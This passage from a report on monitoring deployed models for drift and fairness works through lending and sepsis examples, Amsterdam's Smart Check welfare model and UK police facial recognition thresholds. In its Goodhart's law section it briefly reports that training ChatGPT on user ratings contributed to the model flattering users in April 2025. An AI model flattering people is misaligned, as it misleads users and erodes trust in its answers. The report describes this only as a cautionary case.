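Randomising whole wards or hospitals avoids treating neighbouring patients differently and shows whether patients benefit from the model. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

Small effects are hard to detect even with randomisation. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before anyone trains a model, then testing whether outcomes differ. If a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions, the number needed at the 5% significance level is

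cases per group = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

For rates of 60% and 30%, this gives about 21 people in each group. If a higher interest rate raises defaults from 20% to 21%, it gives about 12,500 borrowers at each interest rate. A sample of that size has only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect, and an 80% chance requires roughly twice as many borrowers. The method assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, so it could miss a policy that helps some borrowers and harms others.

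**Causal adjustment** uses the patients whom doctors chose not to treat. Suppose they leave 20 of the 100 flagged patients untreated:

| | Very ill | Less ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Would deteriorate if untreated | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Left untreated | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Untreated and deteriorated | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Among untreated patients, precision is 10 out of 20, or 50%, which is too low because doctors treated most of the sickest. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that measuring precision only in untreated patients can cause false alarms. To correct the figure, an analyst weights the untreated patients so that they represent all flagged patients who were similarly ill. Each very ill patient counts as 10 and each less ill patient as 3.33, which gives 40 + 20 = 60 out of 100, the correct precision.

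The correction needs the same two assumptions as exact figures for refused loan applicants: treatment depends only on recorded information, and every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, note that the second assumption fails more often the more accurate the model is. Doctors who trust a good model treat nearly everyone it flags. Even in this example, the figure for the very ill is based on five people.

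Feng and colleagues simulated monitors for a model that predicts readmission to hospital, where doctors can respond to a high risk by booking a follow-up appointment. A monitor that ignored the effect of these appointments was sometimes the fastest to detect a problem and sometimes among the slowest. The best check looked for any subgroup in which the predicted risks were too extreme, given the care each patient received. It worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised data, but it requires a model that predicts a separate risk for each treatment option.

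*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) explains that requiring a model to use a treatment's true effect usually makes its predictions less accurate. For example, people on blood pressure drugs often have more heart attacks than people who aren't, because doctors prescribe the drugs to those already at risk. A purely predictive model can therefore associate the drugs with higher risk, even though the drugs reduce it.

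The easiest remedy is to **record the action taken** on each alert, including who saw it, what they did and when. If precision falls, successful treatment could be the reason when staff act on nearly every alert, but not when they ignore the alerts. At Vanderbilt, Davis and colleagues found signs that readmissions were falling relative to a model's predictions, which could mean better care or worse calibration. A log of extra care would have helped to tell which, though it could not have shown what would have happened without that care. A lender should likewise record every payment plan it offers.

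### When decisions change the next applicants

A lender's decisions also affect the people who apply later. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple model in which a borrower's credit score rises by one point if they repay a loan and falls by one if they default. A refused applicant's score stays the same.

Under that rule, the lender's 680 repayments and 80 defaults in group A add 600 points across 1,000 people, an average of 0.6 each. In group B, 840 repayments and 40 defaults add an average of 0.8 each. Each round of lending therefore shifts the gap in average scores by 0.2 points in group B's favour, although the model has the same precision and true positive rate in both groups.

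Making decisions fairer today may not make outcomes fairer in the long run. In simulations, the long-run gap in credit scores between groups was smaller when a bank only maximised its own reward than when it also enforced equal opportunity. One explanation is that lending to people who are likely to default can lower their scores. Because the borrowers were simulated, this result does not justify a real lender dropping fairness checks.

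The monitor estimates the current gap in average scores. It can't simply average the scores of past applicants, because each loan has changed the group's average since then. Suppose a group has ten members, and three applicants in turn have scores of 5, 7 and 6. The first two repay, and each repayment raises the group's average by 0.1. The monitor then does three things:

1. It subtracts the changes that came before each observation, leaving 5, 6.9 and 5.8.
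2. It averages these to estimate the group's starting average, 5.9.
3. It adds back the total change of 0.2, for a current average of 6.1.

It does the same for the other group, then subtracts one result from the other. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 95% margin for the gap is about 1.9 points after 1,000 applicants from each group and 0.6 after 10,000. The guarantee is only pointwise, so it isn't enough for an alarm.

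The monitor requires data on every score, decision and repayment, and the exact effect of each repayment on the average, but no information about how the bank decides or who is likely to repay. It assumes that applicants are a random sample of their group and that repayment follows immediately. Real borrowers take years to repay, and their scores also depend on other lenders. A real lender would probably learn more by checking the current scores of a new random sample each year.

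Predicting from past data requires some assumption about change. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of a coin that has landed tails every time so far. It might do so forever, or it might land heads on every toss from tomorrow, and we can't tell which from past tosses. Similarly, the lender can always calculate last year's gap in refusals, but needs assumptions to estimate next year's.

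People may also stop using a system that works poorly for them, as Henzinger and colleagues describe with non-native speakers and voice assistants. Suppose an assistant fails 5% of 800 native speakers and 20% of 200 non-native speakers, or 8% overall. If half of the non-native speakers leave, the overall failure rate falls to 6.7% even though the assistant has not improved. A deployer should therefore track both how well the system works for each group and how many people in each group use it.

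### When the definitions change

In March 2024, the White House budget office revised the federal categories for race and ethnicity. It combined the separate race and ethnicity questions into one and added a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom agencies had counted as white.

Suppose a lender approves 80% of its 1,000 white applicants and 75% of its Black applicants, a gap of five points. New categories then reclassify 50 of the white applicants as Middle Eastern or North African, 30 of whom were approved. The approval rate for the remaining white applicants is 770 out of 950, or 81.1%, so their gap with Black applicants grows to 6.1 points although no decision has changed. The new category also shows a 21-point gap between Middle Eastern or North African applicants and the remaining white applicants.

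Demographic categories may soon be harder to use. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* on a plan to stop asking about race in the US census. The plan was open for public comment at the time, according to Robles (2026) in *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity*. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, covers a related proposal to end employers' reports on the race and sex of roughly 50 million workers. Without new census data on race, anyone who estimates race from names and addresses would have to rely on increasingly old tables of where each group lives.

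Outcome definitions change too. The lender might start counting any payment that is 90 days late as a default, instead of waiting for staff to declare one. Among the 760 unflagged borrowers in group A, that could raise the number of defaults from 80 to 100, and the rate from 10.5% to 13.2%. The new definition alone would then trigger the lender's alarm, which is set at 13%.

Three habits make such changes manageable. The lender should give every measure a version number, with the exact definition, its start date and the reason for the change. It should run both versions in parallel for a while, and use stored records to recalculate earlier periods under the new definition. With invented figures:

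| Quarter | Version 1: staff declare a default | Version 2: payment 90 days late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 13.2% (recalculated) |
| 2 | 10.7% | 13.4% (recalculated) |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| 5 | Discontinued | 13.4% |

A chart that switched versions after quarter 4 would show a jump from 10.6% to 13.4%. Either column alone shows that almost nothing happened.

Recalculation requires the original records, not just the published rates, and those records must contain the necessary detail. A lender that recorded Middle Eastern applicants as white can't separate them afterwards, so it has to start a new series for them and say so. Before dropping an old definition, a lender should check how its results differ from those of the new one within each group. If staff had been declaring defaults later for group B, the new definition would change the fairness gap as well as the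 overall rate.

A measure can also move because the population has changed. When defaults in group A fell in the improved economy described earlier, a precision gap of 15 points appeared even though the model's error rates had stayed the same. The lender can recalculate precision at the launch base rate of 20%. Correct flags would be 12% of applicants (60% of 20%) and wrong flags would also be 12% (15% of 80%), which gives the original precision of 50%. The lender should report both the current and recalculated precision, because the current figure reflects the applicants it wrongly refuses today, whatever the cause. The calculation needs the true and false positive rates, which the lender can estimate only with trial loans.

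Law and policy can redefine fairness even when lending decisions stay the same. US credit regulation stopped covering disparate impact in July 2026, and NIST is revising its framework. A lender that stopped calculating gaps between groups for that reason would be missing data if a state sued or the rule changed back. It can keep calculating the same measures and record which rules applied at the time.

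### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, the bank Wells Fargo pressed its staff to sell more products to each customer, and some employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The resulting sales figures looked like evidence of customer loyalty. In 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties over the practice, which may have involved about 1.5 million unauthorised deposit accounts.

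Training an AI system on a measure can make that measure less reliable, even if no one cheats. Users' ratings of ChatGPT's replies were a rough measure of helpfulness until OpenAI trained the model on them. OpenAI believes this training contributed to the model's flattery of users in April 2025.

The lender's fairness figures are easy to game. Suppose managers must reduce the 12-point gap in refusal rates, and loan officers persuade 60 of the 240 applicants in group A who face refusal to withdraw first. The group's refusal rate drops to 180 out of 940, or 19.1%, and the gap shrinks to about seven points, though nobody has received an extra loan. The lender would detect this if it counted withdrawals by group or occasionally checked a measure that doesn't affect anyone's bonus.

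Applicants respond to measures as well. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who change their finances to suit a credit model until it no longer works. Retraining helps only until they adapt again. The survey distinguishes performativity from Goodhart's law, and the sepsis alerts support that distinction because successful treatment changes the measured precision without anyone gaming it. Targets could still make matters worse. If a hospital rewarded staff for keeping measured precision at 60%, they would have an incentive to leave patients untreated.

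### Fixed or revised measures

People who want fixed measures mainly want to be able to compare results. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that without standard metrics, organisations may end up with "misleading performance measures". A workshop attendee complained that inconsistent metric calculations made it hard to build shared monitoring tools. Fixed measures also make it harder for a manager to respond to a bad quarter by switching to a more flattering measure.

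The argument for revising measures is that a flawed measure stays flawed however long it is used. A lender that kept the old racial categories so it could compare results over time would have continued to miss the 21-point gap. Staff also have more time to learn how to game a measure that stays the same for years.

Davis and colleagues, writing about models rather than measures, suggest that a model used to compare hospitals should stay stable across all of them, so that a change at one hospital reflects the care there. They suggest more local updating for a model that guides treatment, because it should be accurate for the doctor's own patients. By the same logic, the lender could keep a few fixed measures, such as refusals and defaults by group, for its board and regulators, and revise its working measures as it learns more.

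Even the fixed measures will eventually need to change. As with the original measures, the lender should settle the new definition before anyone sees the results, and managers should not approve a definition used to evaluate them.

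## What to do when an alarm sounds

When a measure crosses its trigger, the deployer has to find the cause before choosing a repair. Retraining a model on faulty data builds the fault into the model, and repairing a data feed won't help if the cause is a real change, such as a recession. A sensible order is to check the data, find out who is affected and since when, distinguish changes in the people being assessed from changes in the model's errors, judge the harm, respond, and measure again. If people are already being seriously harmed, the deployer should pause the system before looking for the cause.

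### Checking the data

Suppose the lender's quarterly figures show that 14.2% of recent group A borrowers without a flag defaulted, up from 10.5% at launch. Group B's rate is still 4.5%, so the gap has grown from 6.0 points to 9.7. That is an increase of 3.7 points, and the monitoring plan allows only three.

An analyst should first recalculate the figure from the original repayment records and confirm that nobody has changed the definition of default, since a new definition could set off the alarm by itself.

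The model's inputs need checking too. In the music service example from Leest and colleagues, active customers can look idle because mismatched identifiers stop the service from linking them to their listening records. The data then needs repair, whereas a real decline in listening might require retraining the model. The service can distinguish a linking failure from a real decline if it records how many customers each link matched and when it last refreshed each table.

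The size of a fault is a poor guide to the damage. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of inputs may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating another input may affect it badly.

### Finding who is affected, and since when

The analyst then breaks the figure down by loan month, branch, product, model version and application details, and compares the dates with a log of changes. Here, the rise begins with loans made after the lender started advertising in large cities, and it occurs only among renters. The analyst should confirm this pattern in cases that weren't used to find it.

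### Separating a changed mix from changed errors

The lender now has more renters, and renters have always defaulted more often. The table shows how much of the increase that explains.

| Group A, no flag | Borrowers at launch | Defaults at launch | Borrowers now | Defaults now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 340 | 17 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Renters | 420 | 63 (15%) | 560 | 98 (17.5%) |
| All | 760 | 80 (10.5%) | 760 | 108 (14.2%) |

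At the old default rates, the new mix of borrowers would have produced 10 + 84 = 94 defaults. Of the 28 extra defaults, 14 therefore come from lending to more renters and 14 from renters defaulting more often. Each half adds 1.8 percentage points to the gap.

The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the analyst applies the new default rates to the old mix first, the higher rate accounts for 10.5 extra defaults and the mix for 17.5. Reversing the order shifts 3.5 defaults from one cause to the other. Those defaults occurred only because the rates and the mix changed together, so they can't be attributed to either alone. The analyst should report both versions.

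The evidence for the two changes is also unequal. Renters went from 55% of these borrowers to 74%, a far larger increase than chance would produce. Their default rate rose by 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 4.6 points, so that rise could be chance. The lender can be sure that its customers have changed, but it does not yet know whether its model has become worse.

### Judging the harm

The lender should ask how many people are affected, how badly, and whether it can undo the damage. Each extra default turns a $1,000 gain into a $4,000 loss, so 28 of them cost $140,000. But a 17.5% risk of default is still below the lender's 20% cut-off, and the lender earns an average of $125 on each loan to a renter. Refusing all 560 renters would have denied loans to 462 people who repaid.

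The people who default suffer too, but the lender can reasonably wait for another quarter's figures before it changes the model. A hospital that found its sepsis model missing more cases in one group than in others could not wait that long.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | The model ranks people well, but its predicted risks are too high or too low | One adjustment for everyone may be wrong for each group |
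| Retrain | The same facts now predict something different | Needs many recent outcomes, which may be biased |
| Change the threshold | The system makes too many errors of one kind | It will make more of the other kind |
| Return to an earlier version | The fault arrived with an update | Does not help if the world has changed |
| Add human review | A person can recognise the errors | Slow, and reviewers may defer to the system |
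| Withdraw the system | The harm is serious, or nobody can explain the fault | The replacement may be worse |

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its predicted risks. Suppose the lender's model still predicts the old default rates for homeowners and renters. It predicts 94 defaults in group A and 40 in group B, but the actual numbers are 108 and 40. Raising every prediction by about 10% corrects the total, but it leaves the average prediction about half a percentage point too low for group A and half a point too high for group B, where it had been right. Some people in group B would cross the 20% cut-off and be denied loans because of a problem among renters in group A.

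The lender could adjust the predictions for renters only. That would be more accurate, but if renters are more common in group A, the lender would refuse more of that group and widen the gap in refusals.

Recalibration that keeps applicants in the same order has the same effect on flags as moving the cut-off. Neither can fix a model that ranks people badly. Retraining can, but the new training data has the gaps described earlier. A lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a hospital's treated patients look less ill than they would have been without treatment.

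Restoring an earlier version is often the fastest repair, as when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, but the deployer must have kept that version and the data feeds it needs. Human review takes longer. Reviewing the 360 flags among the lender's 2,000 applicants takes 90 hours at 15 minutes each.

### What updates did to three surgical models

An update can restore a model's overall performance without closing the gap between groups. Davis and colleagues studied this in 1,739,666 surgical cases at US veterans' hospitals. They built three models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on cases from 2013, without race as an input, and evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

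The study left one copy of each model unchanged. For the other copy, software checked whether predicted risks still matched outcomes across all patients. When the match got worse, the software selected the mildest adequate response: no change, a shift in all the risks, a shift plus stretching or compressing them, or a more flexible correction. It recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The study did not test retraining.

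The groups already differed at the start. The table gives the gaps in percentage points on the 2013 test cases. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Starting gap | Mortality | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 | +9.6 | +9.0 |
| True positive rate, women minus men | +8.6* | −13.8 | −17.9 |
| Accuracy, Black minus white patients | +2.0 | −0.5* | +1.3 |
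| True positive rate, Black minus white patients | +5.4* | +2.0* | +3.4* |

The models were more accurate for women than for men, but two of them detected a smaller share of complications in women. Using a single cut-off for both groups tends to have this effect when one group has fewer complications, as women did here.

Over the next ten years, accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three unchanged models. Updating had mixed effects on the gaps:

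| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened, as accuracy fell faster for Black patients | Remained, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed, as predictions for men got worse | Stayed stable, and was larger in later years than without updates |

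The paper's discussion says the updates reduced the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between the sexes, but its statistical test found no clear effect (p = 0.73 to 0.75).

In the last row, the calibration gap shrank without updates only because the model became worse for men. Updates improved the predictions for both sexes, but more for men, so the gap was larger than it would have been without them. A hospital that rejected the updates because of the larger gap would have left both sexes with worse predictions. Hospitals should check the results for each group before treating a wider gap as harm.

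Men accounted for 91% of the cases, so a correction fitted to all patients was fitted mostly to men. Regardless of group, the updates also restored the readmission model's accuracy but pushed its true positive rate below its starting level. Readmissions had become rarer, so the unchanged model was probably overestimating risk and flagging too many people. Lowering the predicted risks would have removed some correct flags along with the wrong ones.

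Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. They also had too few patients to study racial groups other than Black and white. The results are a good reason to check each group after an update, but they don't show whether retraining or a separate correction for each group would have worked better.

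### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to repair a model by changing its training data, but the repair failed in live use. The city had built the model, called Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, reconstructed the project from the city's code and documents. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

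Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, which did not include nationality or sex, and flagged scores above 0.56. The city trained it on past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, but in ordinary work they picked out only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that these labels were partly subjective.

It first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse gives these results for the original model:

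| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as those with a Western one. By the measure in the last row, non-Dutch applicants fared better, since a flag on one of them was more likely to be right. The city's measure is also practical, because staff can calculate it by checking only the people the model flags.

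To correct the bias, the city gave more weight to past cases that ran against the pattern (Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not) and less to the others. On the old applications, this nearly equalised the share of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

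The city then used the new version on all incoming applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse. The bias reversed. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the project.

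The Municipality of Amsterdam made its case for the model in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in its public register of algorithms, before the pilot results were known. *Researchworthiness* describes the model as fairer than staff on almost all sensitive characteristics and better at finding applications worth investigating. It also stresses that one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide. The entry now lists the model as out of use. The city says it looked for bias, tried to remove it, and stopped when the attempt failed.

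Lighthouse credits Amsterdam with unusual openness. Rotterdam, by contrast, told the journalists that it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The journalists mainly criticise Amsterdam for focusing on one definition of fairness and correcting only for nationality, although the correction made things worse for parents. They also think the city set the threshold too low for the live population and could easily have fixed this.

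Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Lighthouse gives no margins of error and the pilot lasted only three months, so chance may account for part of it. The city made diagnosis harder by completely replacing the old procedure during the pilot. If it had sent a random half of applications to staff as before, it could have compared the two procedures. Stopping was still the right decision, because the pilot had failed on all three of the city's aims and the old procedure remained available.

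### The price of a higher threshold in the UK

British police forces run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on the Police National Database. The software compares a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and returns those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software on a database of about 180,000 images. In the table, a false match is a search for someone not in the database that returned at least one photograph.

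| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A false match can make the person in the returned photograph a suspect, and that person usually belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes these errors but creates another disparity, because the software then finds the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

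Wilding and Boffey, citing police documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500.

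The laboratory's results would not have predicted such a large loss. In those tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 loses only 1.6 points of correct matches, but most of the test photographs were of good quality, and blurred CCTV images probably get lower scores even when the match is right. The 10,500 lost results must also have included wrong matches. Wilding and Boffey do not report how many were right, and the council needed that number to judge the trade-off properly. It could have estimated the number by following up a few hundred of the lost results, chosen at random.

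The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the current threshold. The official *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false matches are large.

The mix of searches also affects each group's share of false matches. With the threshold at 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrests, their share fell to 9%, although the software's error rates had not changed.

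In its defence, the Home Office says trained officers check every match and treat it as a lead rather than evidence. The police reissued their training and guidance, while the Home Office bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in testing and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but the number of people police had questioned by mistake is unknown.

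In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some did too little checking before they acted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings badly weaken the police's defence, which relied on human review to make up for a threshold they knew produced unequal errors.

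The police could also have kept the lower threshold for murders and missing people, with two independent reviewers, and used the higher one elsewhere. They could have moved to newer software sooner, too. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in the supplier's 2018 version to 0.5% in its 2024 version.

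### Who can switch the system off

Responsibility for the police system was divided. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), a minister described the Home Office as the system's provider and police forces as its users, who had to satisfy themselves that they were meeting their legal duty on equality. The chiefs' council set the threshold, and the forces that wanted more leads persuaded it to restore the earlier one. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

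In November 2026, the government announced an independent watchdog for police technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Outside oversight is welcome but slow, so an organisation also needs someone inside who can act on an alarm the same day. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, before the regulator audited it (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

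The lender's fair lending officer should be able to pause the model without asking the head of lending, whose targets depend on it. Restarting the model should be harder than pausing it. The lender could require approval from a senior manager outside the lending department and written evidence that the cause of the alarm has been fixed.

The power to stop a system is little use if the organisation cannot work without it. Assessing 2,000 applications by hand at 15 minutes each takes 500 hours, so the lender should decide in advance who would do this and which applications could wait. If a supplier runs the model, the lender also needs a way to disconnect it without relying on the supplier.

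### Checking that the response worked

After a repair, the deployer should measure the gap again on new cases, along with anything the repair could have made worse. Amsterdam's correction appeared to work on old applications but failed on new ones. Checking only the gap between nationalities would also have missed the harm to parents.

Comparing the gap before and after a fix can mislead, because alarms tend to sound in unusually bad months. Suppose the true gap in the lender's flag rates has settled at 15 points, and the measured gap varies around it by chance with a standard deviation of 1.7. The alarm sounds when the measured gap reaches 17, and in those months it averages 17.8. The next month's gap will average 15 even if nobody does anything, and a manager who had just retrained the model would credit the retraining with an improvement of nearly three points.

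It is safer to keep the old version running in the background on the same applicants, as Davis and colleagues did with their unchanged models, and compare its results with those of the repaired version. The lender could also introduce the repair at a random half of its branches first.

The lender will have to wait about a year for repayments before it can tell whether the predictions for renters have improved. It should keep the alarm open until then and decide now what would close it, such as a predicted default rate for renters within two percentage points of the actual rate.
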